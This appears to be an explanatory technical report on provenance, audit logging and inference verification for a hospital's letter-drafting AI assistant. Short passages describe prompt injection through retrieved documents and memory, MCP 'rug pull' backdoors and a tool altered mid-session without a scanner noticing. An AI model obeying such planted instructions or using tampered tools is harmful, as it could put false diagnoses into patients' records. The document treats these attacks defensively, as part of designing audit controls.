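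This boundary doesn't exist for the model, which receives both tool definitions and messages as tokens. Suppose a clinician corrects a letter and the assistant saves a note to memory that says "For patients from the eye clinic, mention diabetes." The note would affect later letters just as a line in the system prompt would, but H would stay the same. Xia and colleagues accordingly count memory as a possible source of skills as well as of ordinary information.

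Retrieved documents can also contain instructions. If a leaflet in the hospital's index included the sentence "always recommend a diabetes check", the auditor could use the index hash to help show that the sentence was there, but not that the search had returned it for a particular letter. Attackers can plant such text, and Zhou cites a dataset in which planted content succeeded in every trial against undefended agents. The ledger helps an investigator find where the text entered, but doesn't block it.

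A tool that runs arbitrary code also makes the boundary less clear. H shows that the agent has the tool, but the code comes from the conversation, so the hash is almost no help in predicting what the agent will do with the tool.

The distinction therefore helps in deciding which changes need approval, but it is a poor guide to what a provenance record can omit. To explain a letter, an auditor needs everything the model read, so the run record must also cover the memories, retrieved passages and tool results.

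### Which skills took part in a run

A folder of installed skills doesn't show which ones the model used for a given letter. Many agents first show the model only each skill's name and a short description, then load the full instructions if the model or the user picks that skill. Xia and colleagues propose a bill of materials for each run that records these stages. If the hospital added four skills to its assistant, the entries for one letter might be:

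| Skill | Version | Status in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge letter style | 4 | Activated: full instructions loaded |
| Diabetes follow-up | 2 | Exposed: name and description only |
| Appointment booking | 6 | Installed, but not shown to the model |
| Children's letters | 3 | Excluded: adult ward |

The second line could matter to the patient who complained. The model never loaded the diabetes skill's instructions, but the skill's description put the word "diabetes" in the model's context. The record can't show whether that caused the error. The first line also doesn't prove that the model followed the style instructions it loaded.

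Software can write this bill during the run or reconstruct it later from logs that share identifiers. The full bill is still a proposal that combines features that exist separately. For example, Snowflake's Cortex Agents logs which skill the agent selected, along with its input and result, while the configuration shows where the skill came from, so someone still has to connect the two to find the version. Xia and colleagues compared eight agent systems with their design and found 15 functions partly or wholly missing, 14 of them in recording, verifying and revising skills. They warn that incomplete records can create false assurance.

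### Signed skills

The run-specific bill identifies a skill but doesn't show who checked it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that each skill consist of a manifest, content and a signature over both in canonical form. The manifest has five required fields: a security classification, the actions the skill may take, the signer, a version number that can only increase, and a verification level.

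Before the session starts, the software reads the manifest and rejects it if any fields are unknown or missing. It looks up the signer in a list of trusted keys and verifies the signature. It then checks that the classification is within both the signer's and the operator's clearance, and that the signer has authority to grant the stated verification level. Finally, it registers the permitted actions. The agent cannot change a loaded skill without approval. If a change is approved, the log keeps the skill's hashes from before and after it, and the skill must be verified again before the next session.

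The verification level records the evidence about a skill's behavior, separately from whether its signature is genuine. Every skill starts as "unverified", no matter who signed it, and at that level a person must approve each of its irreversible actions. "Declared" means that a trusted signer has examined the skill, "tested" means that it has passed adversarial trials, and "formal" means that a computer-checked proof covers its behavior. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration.

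A skill passes the trials only if every change the agent made matches an approved entry in the log and every approved entry matches a real change. Across 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison passed every clean run and caught every planted fault. However, it checks only the type of action and its target, so a skill that saved a false diagnosis in the correct patient's letter would pass.

### What bills of materials for AI add

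A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their origins, so that a company can find the products that contain a faulty library. Two standard formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have extensions for AI. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) argue in *TAIBOM* that these formats can list a dataset and a model but don't cryptographically link the model to its training data. Their design signs the hashes of the training data, training code, weights, settings and inference software, and links them in sequence.

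The manifest identifies version 7 of the adapter, but TAIBOM would also let the hospital's auditor identify the letters that the provider used to train it. If these included a test letter about an invented patient with diabetes, an investigator with access to the archived data could find it.

However, TAIBOM describes a system and has no entry for a single request or response, so all 100,000 of the month's letters would point to the same bill of materials. It also doesn't mention adapters or retrieval indexes by name, although its general entries for weights and data could hold them.

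A bill of materials can cover a single run. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) adds fields to CycloneDX for the hashes of the model, the software container and the output, and for run settings such as quantization and device type. The researchers designed it for secure research environments and tested it on a model that predicts cancer outcomes. One job in such an environment might produce a few tables and plots, so a full bill for each job makes sense. The hospital would repeat the same list of components 100,000 times a month, so one manifest and many short run records suit it better.

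Radanliev and colleagues also cite research showing that different programs often produce different bills of materials for the same software. A mismatch between two bills is therefore weak evidence of tampering unless the same program made both.

### An edited tool description

Suppose that on October 20 a developer changes the description of the patient-record lookup from "Returns the patient's diagnoses" to "Returns the patient's confirmed and suspected diagnoses". The code stays the same. The model reads the description when it interprets the tool's results, so the edit could change a letter. If the provider hashes the definition and the code together, two values change:

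| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tool: patient-record lookup | e806…2c19 | 41d7…f0a6 |
| Manifest | d27b…4e90 | 8ac3…25be |

Run records from then on contain 8ac3…25be, and an auditor who compares the two manifests finds one changed line. The change shows up only if the hash covers the description. Zhou's descriptor for closed tools lists the name, version and interface, so a provider that followed it literally might leave the description out of the hash.

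Hashing only a tool's description is no better, because the tool can change while its description stays the same. *SchemaCaps* (2026) reports a test of mcp-scan 0.4.2, a security scanner that stored an MD5 hash of each tool's description. Partway through a session, a test server removed a restriction on a file-reading tool and added an input for an outside web address. The server kept the tool's name and description, and the scanner gave no warning.

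Requiring approval whenever the hash of the whole definition changes can produce too many requests. In the updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, this policy would have triggered 2,004 requests for renewed approval, 807 of them for edits to a description or title alone. Metere warns that people who face too many requests approve them without looking. The provider can avoid this by recording every new hash but asking for approval only when a tool's permissions or accepted inputs change.

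Separate hashes would help sort changes by which part of a record was edited. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a public registry of tool servers for 89 days and stored two hashes for each server, one of its whole entry and one of its description. If only the whole-entry hash changes, the edit was outside the description.

### A remote tool that changes behind the same description

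The medicines lookup runs on another company's servers, and the hospital's provider has never seen its code. Suppose a patient takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome. Until October 10, the lookup lists both that condition and type 2 diabetes as uses for the drug. The vendor then shortens the entry to "type 2 diabetes". On October 14, the assistant looks up metformin and writes that the patient has diabetes.

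The tool's name, description and inputs have not changed, so its hash is still 0b7d…94aa and the manifest's hash is still d27b…4e90, and all the auditor's comparisons succeed. Zhou acknowledges this limitation for closed tools.

Many agents reach remote tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, points out that the protocol has no built-in way to identify a tool definition by its hash. The catalog uses the term "rug pull" for a trusted server that becomes harmful, for example when its operator adds a backdoor without changing the interface.

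In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and found that the registry doesn't record versions of tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6 percent had at some point changed a description or destination without changing their identifiers. In 370 cases, the server's address moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine and doesn't claim that they were malicious. But the registry's records don't distinguish routine moves from takeovers, and they don't show changes in a tool's behavior.

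In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different responses even though their versions were fixed. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates, and one recommended pages of Amazon's cloud documentation. The other three changed after a reinstallation because the developers had fixed the tool's version but allowed a range of versions for a library it used.

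### Pinning, probing, signing and recording

One remedy is to pin the server's build, so that the assistant uses only software with a known hash. Kraishan recommends that clients remember each server's host and the hash of its package, and alert the user if either changes. It would be better for the hospital's provider to run the medicines lookup itself, from a container image that includes every library. This would have prevented the three changes after reinstallation. But a pinned program can still query a database that changes, as in the metformin case. If the vendor keeps running the server, the provider must also rely on the vendor's claim about which build is in use, unless trusted hardware attests to it.

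The provider could instead test the tool's behavior. Chen and colleagues record a trusted tool's responses to many inputs, later resend a secret selection of those inputs, and compare the answers after removing details such as timestamps. In one experiment, an agent carried out 16 tasks with tools that the researchers had secretly altered. Wrong tool results affected 15 tasks without the check and nine with it. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test inputs never triggered the altered behavior. The agent got full marks for task success with or without the check, so that score did not reveal the wrong values.

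This limitation would matter for the medicines lookup. If a change affects a fraction f of possible inputs, m independent random tests will all miss it with probability (1 − f)^m. If the vendor altered one medicine out of 2,000, 512 tests would miss the change 77 percent of the time. The tests also require a trustworthy first recording, and they must not alter any real data.

With signed responses, the vendor would sign each answer together with a hash of the request, the time and its build number, so that the auditor could detect any later change by the provider. As a similar safeguard, Zhou's ledger has both sender and receiver sign each interaction. The signed answer or build number could still be false, as with a signed manifest, and the scheme depends on the vendor's cooperation.

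The provider can record the tool's outputs without help from the vendor. It would store each response exactly as the model received it and put the hash in the run record. It needs the text as well as the hash because calling the tool again in December might return a newer entry. This means keeping more medical data, so the hospital has to restrict access to the stored text and decide how long to keep it.

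For the metformin error, a recorded output is the most useful of these measures. The auditor could open record 48,213, see that the lookup had returned only "type 2 diabetes", and compare this with a response from before October 10. If the vendor had also signed the output, the auditor would not have to trust the provider to have stored what the vendor actually sent.

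## How is an output tied to a run record, and the record protected from change?

The auditor could trace the metformin error because record 48,213 held the right details and nobody had altered them. Both conditions depend on the provider, whose software wrote the record and who may want to change it after a patient complains.

### The fields of a run record

The hospital's simplified run record has seven fields. A record that also covers routing, retrieved text and attempts at alteration needs about ten:

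| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Record number | Where the record belongs in the sequence |
| One-time number from the hospital | Whether the provider made the record for this request or reused an old one |
| Hash of the full request | Whether a given prompt, with its retrieved passages and tool results, is the recorded one |
| Hash of the response | Whether a given letter is the recorded one |
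| Hash of the manifest | Which components the provider lists as in force |
| Model and backend | Which model the router chose and which server ran it |
| Sampling settings and seed | How to repeat the run |
| Time | When, by the provider's clock, the letter was ready |
| Hash of the previous record | Whether someone has changed an earlier record |
| Signature | Whose key signed all of the above |

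The one-time number, which cryptographers call a nonce, prevents replay. Suppose the hospital sends the same request on Monday and Thursday. Without the nonce, the provider could save money on Thursday by returning Monday's response and signed record, and every hash and signature would verify. The hospital's software therefore sends a new random number with each request, and the provider must include it in the record before signing. The hospital rejects any record that lacks the number it just sent.

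The hospital's random number also lets the auditor establish the earliest time the record could have been made, because the provider can't have included the number before the hospital generated it. The time written in the record doesn't establish this, because it comes from the provider's clock and a dishonest provider can enter any time.

How well a signature protects the record depends on who signs. If only the provider signs, it can later replace the request hash in the record and sign again. In Zhou's ledger, both parties sign, so a compromised agent can't claim that it received a harmless request. The ledger also stores a hash of each party's certificate, which lets an investigator check what each agent had permission to do at the time. A security chip can also sign the record, which ties the record to a particular machine.

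### Hashes of short answers

If the assistant answers a clinician's question with "yes", anyone who can read the log can find the answer by hashing "yes" and "no" and checking which hash matches, as with the clinic's "diabetic" field. The hash of "yes" is also the same for every patient, so a reader could see which patients got the same answer even without guessing what it was.

Long texts can have the same weakness. A 300-word discharge letter may follow a template that every employee knows. If the only unknown part is one of 70,000 diagnosis codes, a laptop can fill in each code, hash the letter and find the match within seconds. Zhou's ledger relies on plain SHA-256 hashes to keep its content private, which works for long, unpredictable texts but not for a one-word reply or a filled-in form.

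The clinic's remedy, a secret random value often called a salt, works here too. The provider generates a new one for each text:

h = H( r + text ),

where r is 32 random bytes. Someone who guesses "yes" now has to guess r as well, and there are 2^256 possibilities. The provider sends r to the hospital with the response, and the hospital stores it with the letter and outside the log. An auditor who receives both can recompute h.

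The random value must have a fixed length. Otherwise, a provider that hashed a random value r followed by "not diabetic" could later claim that the random value was r followed by "not " and that the text was "diabetic". Both versions produce the same bytes when joined, so they have the same hash.

Because the hash includes a random value r, the auditor can no longer find a record by hashing the letter and searching the log for the result, so the hospital has to store the record number with each letter. If the hospital loses r, nobody can check the letter against the log. When the hospital has to delete a patient's data, it can therefore destroy the letter and r together and leave the hash in the log, since nobody can use the hash without r to test a guess at what the letter said.

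### Which text the hash covers

The record has a hash of the response, but a response can exist in several versions. Suppose the assistant drafts a letter that includes a relative's phone number. The provider's output filter removes the number, and a clinician then corrects a dose before sending the letter. This leaves three texts, here with invented hashes:

| Text | Hash | Who holds the text |
|---|---|---|
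| Output of the model | 5b0e…41fc | Provider |
| Text after the filter | 17c9…e2a8 | Provider and hospital |
| Letter to the patient | 90da…6e35 | Hospital and patient |

If the provider records only the hash of the model's raw output, the hospital can't match it to anything it received. If the provider records only the hash of the filtered text, an auditor who re-runs the model also has to re-run the filter before comparing. The provider should therefore record both hashes and label them. Neither matches the patient's letter, so the hospital should add its own entry with the hash of the final letter, the editor's name and the provider's record number. The hospital also has to keep the texts, because an auditor can't tell from two different hashes whether someone corrected a dose or forged a diagnosis.

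In the case of the London man with the false diabetes diagnosis, such entries for each saved version would have let an investigator check the spokesman's account of how the mistake got into the file.

Many services stream a response, sending it piece by piece while the model is still generating it. The software can update a SHA-256 calculation with each piece, but the final hash and signature exist only after the last one, when the clinician may already have read most of the letter. If the connection breaks after 180 of 300 words, the provider may hold a hash of all 300 words while the hospital has a text that matches no record. The provider could instead sign a hash of the text so far after every 50 words, which would let the hospital verify the first 150. Both sides also have to agree on which bytes to hash, normally just the text and not the packaging that carries each piece over the network.

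### A format for health records

HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* offers a real format for recording the use of AI. HL7 is a standards organization, and FHIR is its format for exchanging health data. FHIR stores each item, such as a lab result or a care plan, as a separate "resource". The version that HL7 put to a ballot in January 2026 defines an AI Provenance profile, a set of rules for a resource that describes how AI helped to produce other resources. It compares with the hospital's run record as follows:

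| Run record | HL7's AI Provenance profile |
|---|---|
| Response | Required: a reference to the resource, usually to a specific version |
| Model | Required: a reference to a description of the AI system |
| Time | Required for the entry, optional for the event itself |
| Request and other inputs | Optional |
| Manifest hash, seed and sampling settings | No field of their own |
| Signature | Optional |

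The profile also requires a reason code, which marks the entry as one about AI. The time of the event can differ from the time of the entry. In HL7's example *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, AI extracts lab results from a PDF. The event starts at 12:00, and the entry is recorded at 12:05.

A doctor can use a record in this format to see which AI system a hospital used and who reviewed the result. The record is weaker as evidence, because an entry can meet the profile's requirements without a hash or signature. A hospital that wants stronger evidence can use the optional signature field. HL7's *Digital Signatures* allows a Provenance resource to carry a detached signature, which is stored separately from the content it covers.

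For filtered and edited texts, HL7 suggests in a working version from July 2026 listing an automatic output check as an additional device among the authors, and a human reviewer as another author. For later changes, *FHIR Digital Signatures* (2024) describes a chain of signed versions. When a medicine's status changes from "active" to "complete", the server keeps the old version and creates a new one. A new Provenance entry identifies who made the change and why, carries the new signature, and can state that the old signature was valid before the change. The hospital could handle the clinician's corrected dose the same way.

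HL7's July version recommended both a label for AI-influenced data and a Provenance entry, but did not enforce the label. In a working version from November 2026, HL7 makes the label mandatory and the Provenance entry optional, and warns software developers not to assume that a missing entry means AI was not involved. The label shows only that AI influenced some part of the data, not how much or whether a clinician checked it.

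### Logging duties in the EU

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, or monitoring how it operates in use.

The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, such as their faces. These systems must log the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act doesn't specify exactly which data other systems must record.

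Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organizations that use the systems. If a patient complains after seven months, the record may no longer exist. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions hashes, signatures or any other way to detect a changed log.

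An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, the date moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Latham & Watkins' *Deciphering the EU AI Act* gives the new date as August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The amendment (text on EUR-Lex) also lets the European Commission limit specific duties, including logging, for such products where product-safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify those cases.

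If the hospital were in the EU and its assistant were part of a medical device that needed outside approval, the 2028 date would apply. A tool that only drafts letters may not count as high-risk.

### A chain of three records

Ordinary logs give an auditor little protection against later changes. Zhou examined 10,796 OpenTelemetry traces of an NVIDIA research assistant. OpenTelemetry is a common format for recording what software does. Each step in a trace refers to the one before it by an identifier, so anyone with access to the storage could edit, delete or reorder steps without detection. The traces also held the full text of inputs and outputs, which would be a serious privacy risk for a hospital.

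A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, and the software then hashes the whole record:

h(n) = H( record n + h(n − 1) ).

Three consecutive records in the hospital's log might have these invented values:

| Record | Hash of the previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|
| 48,212 | 1f60…ab27 | 7d19…e3c4 |
| 48,213 | 7d19…e3c4 | a482…5f90 |
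| 48,214 | a482…5f90 | 36cb…018d |

Suppose an employee of the provider wants to hide which components were in use on October 14 and replaces the manifest hash in record 48,213. The auditor recomputes the record's hash and gets e95b…72d6 instead of a482…5f90, so the check fails. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e95b…72d6, record 48,213 passes, but the check fails at record 48,214, which still contains a482…5f90 as the hash of the previous record.

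The employee can also correct record 48,214, which gives it a new hash, 5ac8…d13b. If it is the last record, the whole file passes every check again. Signatures prevent an outsider from doing this, but the provider has the key and can sign the new records. The only trace is that the chain now ends in 5ac8…d13b instead of 36cb…018d, and an auditor needs an earlier copy of the final hash to notice.

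An even simpler attack is to delete the last record. If record 48,214 is deleted, the auditor's check still passes, because records 48,212 and 48,213 have the right hashes and link correctly, and no later record refers to the missing one.

Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, describe a gateway that lets AI agents read data from medical devices, such as patient monitors, but not operate them. They tested its audit log by changing the first of four chained records. The software detected the change and stopped adding records. They note that the log's chain can reveal changed, inserted or reordered records, and deletions anywhere except at the end. To detect a deletion at the end, an auditor needs a reference point outside the log.

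### Anchors outside the provider's control

An anchor is a copy of the log's latest hash in a place that the provider can't rewrite, such as the hospital's own archive, an independent timestamping service or a public blockchain. Suppose that every hour the provider sends the hospital the number and hash of its latest record, and one of these messages is "48,214, 36cb…018d". If the provider later deletes record 48,214 from the end of its log, the log will be one record short of the anchor. If it rewrites record 48,213 and everything after it, the hash of record 48,214 will no longer match the anchor.

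The provider can still alter records that it has not yet anchored. At 100,000 letters a month, an average of about 134 letters accumulate between hourly anchors and more than 3,200 between daily ones. Anchoring each record as the provider creates it would prevent this but would require sending an external message for every letter.

An anchor also establishes the latest time a record could have been made. If the hospital generated the one-time number for record 48,213 at 10:41 and received an anchor covering that record at 11:00, the provider must have made the record between those times, even if its clock showed a different time.

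### Merkle logs

To connect record 48,213 to a later anchor, the auditor has to recompute the hash of every record in between, which is easy but requires having all those records. A patient who wanted to check a single letter would also have to receive other patients' records, including at least their times and settings.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The provider arranges the records in a tree and signs a tree head, a short statement with the number of records and the root hash. It can then give record 48,213 to the patient with an inclusion proof, the few neighboring hashes needed to recompute the root. For a log of 100,000 records, the proof contains 17 hashes, the same number as for 100,000 files.

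The provider also has to show that it has only added records and has not altered old ones. It does this with a consistency proof. Let R4 be the root of a log with four records, A to D, computed in the same way as for the four files earlier. After the provider adds records E and F, the root becomes

R6 = H( R4 + H(H(E) + H(F)) ).

Suppose the hospital saved R4 last week and the provider now presents R6. The provider sends a single hash, H(H(E) + H(F)). The hospital joins it to its own copy of R4, hashes the result and compares it with R6. If the provider had altered record B since then, it would have computed R6 from a different value in place of R4, and no hash it sent would make the hospital's result match R6 unless it had found a collision. When the number of records under the saved root is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, and the hospital rebuilds both roots from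 them. For a log of 100,000 records, a consistency proof has at most 18 hashes.

Certificate Transparency already uses logs of this kind for website certificates, and Zhou suggests them as an alternative to a ledger controlled by one operator. The logs are append-only in the sense that a reader who keeps old tree heads can detect any change other than an addition. The provider can still delete records from its own disks, but it can't produce a valid proof afterwards.

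### Witnesses against split logs

A provider could also keep two logs, showing the hospital one in which record 48,213 lists the approved model and a regulator another in which the same record lists a different model. Each log has its own root, signatures and valid proofs, so neither the hospital nor the regulator would find a fault in the log it sees. They would discover the discrepancy if they compared tree heads, but they may not know of each other.

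Witnesses are independent organizations that make this comparison routinely. Each witness remembers the last tree head it signed. When the provider presents a new one, the witness asks for a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it. Witnesses need to see only hashes, so they learn nothing about the patients.

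The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures. Two contradictory tree heads then need six signatures in total, so at least one witness must have signed both. An honest witness would never do that, but the provider needs to corrupt only one. If readers require four signatures, the two heads need eight, so at least three witnesses must have signed both. But the log then can't issue a tree head that readers will accept if two of the five witnesses are offline.

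In Zhou's basic design, a single organization runs the ledger. Zhou assumes that it will not omit or reorder records, and relies on the signatures and the chain to expose changes to their content. Having several operators approve each new record would reduce the need to trust any one of them, but would slow recording.

Witnesses do not check whether a record is true. If the provider enters the wrong model in record 48,213 and shows everyone the same log, all five witnesses will sign it.

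### AuditWeave's design and cost

Nakrani's AuditWeave uses a plain hash chain. It divides a task into events of six types: a source document, a retrieval, a data transformation, an inference by a model, a decision, and an attestation, in which a person signs off on an earlier event. Each event links to the events it depends on. For the hospital's letter, the clinician's approval would link to the model's output, the output to the result of the medicines lookup, and that result to the patient's file. An auditor can start from the letter and get the evidence behind it in reading order, along with the result of the integrity check. With a single run record, the auditor would have to work out those connections. An event can hold a document's SHA-256 hash instead of its text, which avoids copying confidential documents.

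Nakrani timed the recording and checking of events on one processor core. Over 10,000 events, recording took 22.42 microseconds per event, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for adding a plain entry to a list. Users would not notice the delay, because a typical model step takes at least tens of milliseconds. As the log grew from 100 to 100,000 events, the recording time rose from about 27 to 39 microseconds per event, while the checking time stayed at about 12. Checking all 100,000 events took 1.21 seconds.

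Signing each record takes longer. Zhou's software needed 448 microseconds to sign and store one record and 3.46 seconds to audit 100,000 records. At 448 microseconds each, signing and storing records for the hospital's letters would add about 45 seconds of computing time a month.

Nakrani also tampered with logs 2,000 times, split equally among edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions, and the check detected every case. This result follows from the mathematics of the chain, so it shows that the software works as designed. The 500 deletions presumably left the last event in place, because a plain chain can't reveal that the last event was removed. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the entire chain, and leaves outside anchors and signatures by individual reviewers to later versions. Until then, the hospital would have to add its own anchor.

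### Events that nobody recorded

All these methods protect only records that exist. If a letter was never logged, there is no gap in the chain, the tree or even the record numbers, and the witnesses sign as usual.

Zhou shows that when agents pass work to each other, one missing record can also make later steps unverifiable. Suppose the assistant hands a letter to a translation agent, which hands it on to a mailing agent. If the record of the first handover is missing, the auditor can't show that the translation agent received the assistant's text. Re-running the translation won't help, because there is no verified input to use. The gap affects the later steps even if their own records are complete.

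The provider can reduce accidental omissions by logging each request before the model starts and adding the response afterwards. Its software would withhold the response if it could not write to the log, and a crash partway through would leave a visibly incomplete record. But the auditor has to trust that the provider runs this software for every request.

The provider sends each letter with a receipt, a signed copy of the run record that the hospital can keep as its own evidence. The hospital's software rejects any letter without one. The hospital asks for an inclusion proof for each receipt at the end of the month. If the provider can't supply one, the hospital can prove the omission, because it has the provider's signature on a record that the log doesn't contain. This works only if the hospital keeps the receipts and checks them. It doesn't cover outputs that never reach the hospital,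 such as those from the assistant's background calls to other models.

The hospital can also compare the log with invoices. The mail system's count revealed the 360 missing records in the earlier example, but it leaves out drafts that clinicians discard, which invoices can include. If the hospital pays for each request, a provider that omits one from the log must either forgo the payment or let the invoice and the log disagree. A flat monthly fee gives the auditor no count to compare. Matching totals are weaker evidence than matching items, because one missing record and one invented record cancel out. An auditor who selects letters for testing should draw them from the mail system, since a letter without a record cannot appear in a sample taken from the log.

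Receipts and invoices are useful because the hospital and the provider have different interests. If both want a letter to disappear, the hospital can delete its receipt and the provider can leave the request off the invoice, and the patient's copy may be the only evidence left.

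## Can the link be checked by running the model again?

Even a log with honest witnesses can list the wrong model in record 48,213. To check whether the listed configuration produced the letter, the auditor can load the weights named in the manifest, run the model with the recorded request and seed, and compare the output with the letter. If the text is several hundred words long, an identical output would be strong evidence for the origin claim. A different output would be much weaker evidence against it, because an honest provider's model can also produce different text on a second run.

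### Why the same model gives different text

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, rounds to 100, and then loses the second 0.4 in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to exactly zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

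A model's scores come from very long sums, so their last digits also depend on the order of addition. Thinking Machines found that differences between runs are not mainly caused by the parallel cores of a graphics chip, which can finish in an unpredictable order and are often blamed. The operations that generate text normally don't depend on which core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one chip gave identical bits every time.

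Servers group requests from different customers into batches, and the size of these batches varies. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single sum among several cores and combines their partial results, which changes the rounding. The hospital's request can therefore get slightly different scores on a busy morning and at 3 a.m., even with the same weights on the same chip.

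A different chip, driver version or way of dividing the model among chips also changes the order. Some models also send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. *DiFR* points out that the choice of experts can depend on the other requests in the batch, because each expert has limited capacity.

Most of these differences don't change the text. They matter when two tokens are almost tied, because a tiny shift then changes which token the model picks, and the model continues from a different text. In 2025, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

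The most common answer appeared 78 times. If a provider had honestly served that answer, an auditor who reran the model once and compared hashes would have had about an 8 percent chance of a match.

### Deterministic kernels

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip. Thinking Machines wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, built on this work.

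If the hospital's provider used such kernels, the auditor could regenerate any letter and require an exact match. But the guarantee holds only for one type of chip and one set of software versions. EigenAI therefore fixes the chip type and driver version in its requests. A provider with several types of chip, or with custom kernels, can't offer an outside verifier an exact match so easily. The verifier then needs a test that allows for rounding differences but still detects a different model.

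### How Token-DiFR works

In November 2025, *DiFR* introduced a test of this kind called Token-DiFR. The verifier feeds the request and the provider's finished letter into the model together and gets the scores for every position in one pass, without generating a new letter. The scores for the 200th token are computed from the provider's own first 199, so an early difference can't throw off the rest of the comparison. Scoring a finished text is also three to five times faster than generating it.

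The provider and the verifier use the same seed, so in Gumbel-Max sampling they add the same noise to the scores. At temperature T, the total for token i is

z(i) = s(i) + T × g(i), where g(i) = −ln(−ln u(i)).

Here s(i) is the token's score, also called its logit, and u(i) is a random number between 0 and 1 that the seed determines.

Picking the token with the highest total gives each token the right probability. Write w(i) = exp(s(i)/T) and e(i) = −ln u(i). Then z(i)/T = −ln(e(i)/w(i)), so the token with the highest total is the one with the smallest e(i)/w(i). That ratio behaves like the random waiting time for an event with an average rate of w(i). Event i comes first with probability w(i)/Σ w(j), which is the formula for p(i) given at the start. The choice is random as long as the seed is unknown, but once both sides know the seed, they can pick different tokens only if their scores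 differ.

The verifier computes all the totals from its own scores and measures how far the provider's token falls below the winner:

gap = (highest total) − z(claimed token).

Suppose a letter reads "Please come back in" and three tokens could follow, at temperature 1:

| Next token | Score | Noise | Total | Gap if the provider claims it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| three | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
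| six | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 1.9 |

The verifier's choice is "three". If the letter has "two", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding could explain. The provider's chip might have computed scores of 2.06 and 1.85 for the first two tokens, giving totals of 2.16 and 2.15, so that "two" wins. If the letter has "six", rounding would have to account for a gap of 1.9, so a different model, a different seed or a later edit is much more likely.

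One gap is weak evidence, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from set-ups known to be honest. It also caps very large gaps, because many services discard unlikely tokens before they pick one, and a token the verifier has discarded would otherwise get an infinite gap.

Such tokens occur in honest runs too, because rounding can push a token just over the cutoff. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, they made up about four in 10,000 tokens. If the hospital's letters average 400 tokens, the month's 100,000 letters contain 40 million tokens. At the same rate, an honest provider would produce about 16,000 such tokens, so the auditor can't treat each one as a forgery.

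The hospital should choose the seed, or at least make sure that the provider can't. Otherwise, the provider could generate the letter with many seeds, keep the version it preferred and record that version's seed, and the letter would still pass the test.

### What Token-DiFR detected

The researchers tested three open models with between 8 and 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. To produce honest variation, they changed the chip type, the number of chips and the serving software. They then introduced faults one at a time, including 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache of the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, and a wrong seed.

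In most honest set-ups, more than 98 percent of tokens matched the verifier's choice exactly. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, some honest set-ups reached only 95 to 97 percent. These rates are for single tokens, with the model reading the provider's own text. Zhou, however, cites the 98 percent as a result about regenerated sequences. If each token had an independent 98 percent chance of matching, all 400 tokens of a letter would match only about 0.03 percent of the time.

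The 4-bit models still matched 92 to 93 percent of tokens. Most tokens therefore reveal nothing about the fault, and the verifier has to collect many of them. The table shows how well the test separated faulty from honest runs of Qwen3-30B. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, counting only thresholds that would raise false alarms in fewer than 1 percent of honest cases:

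| Tokens examined | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 | Wrong seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
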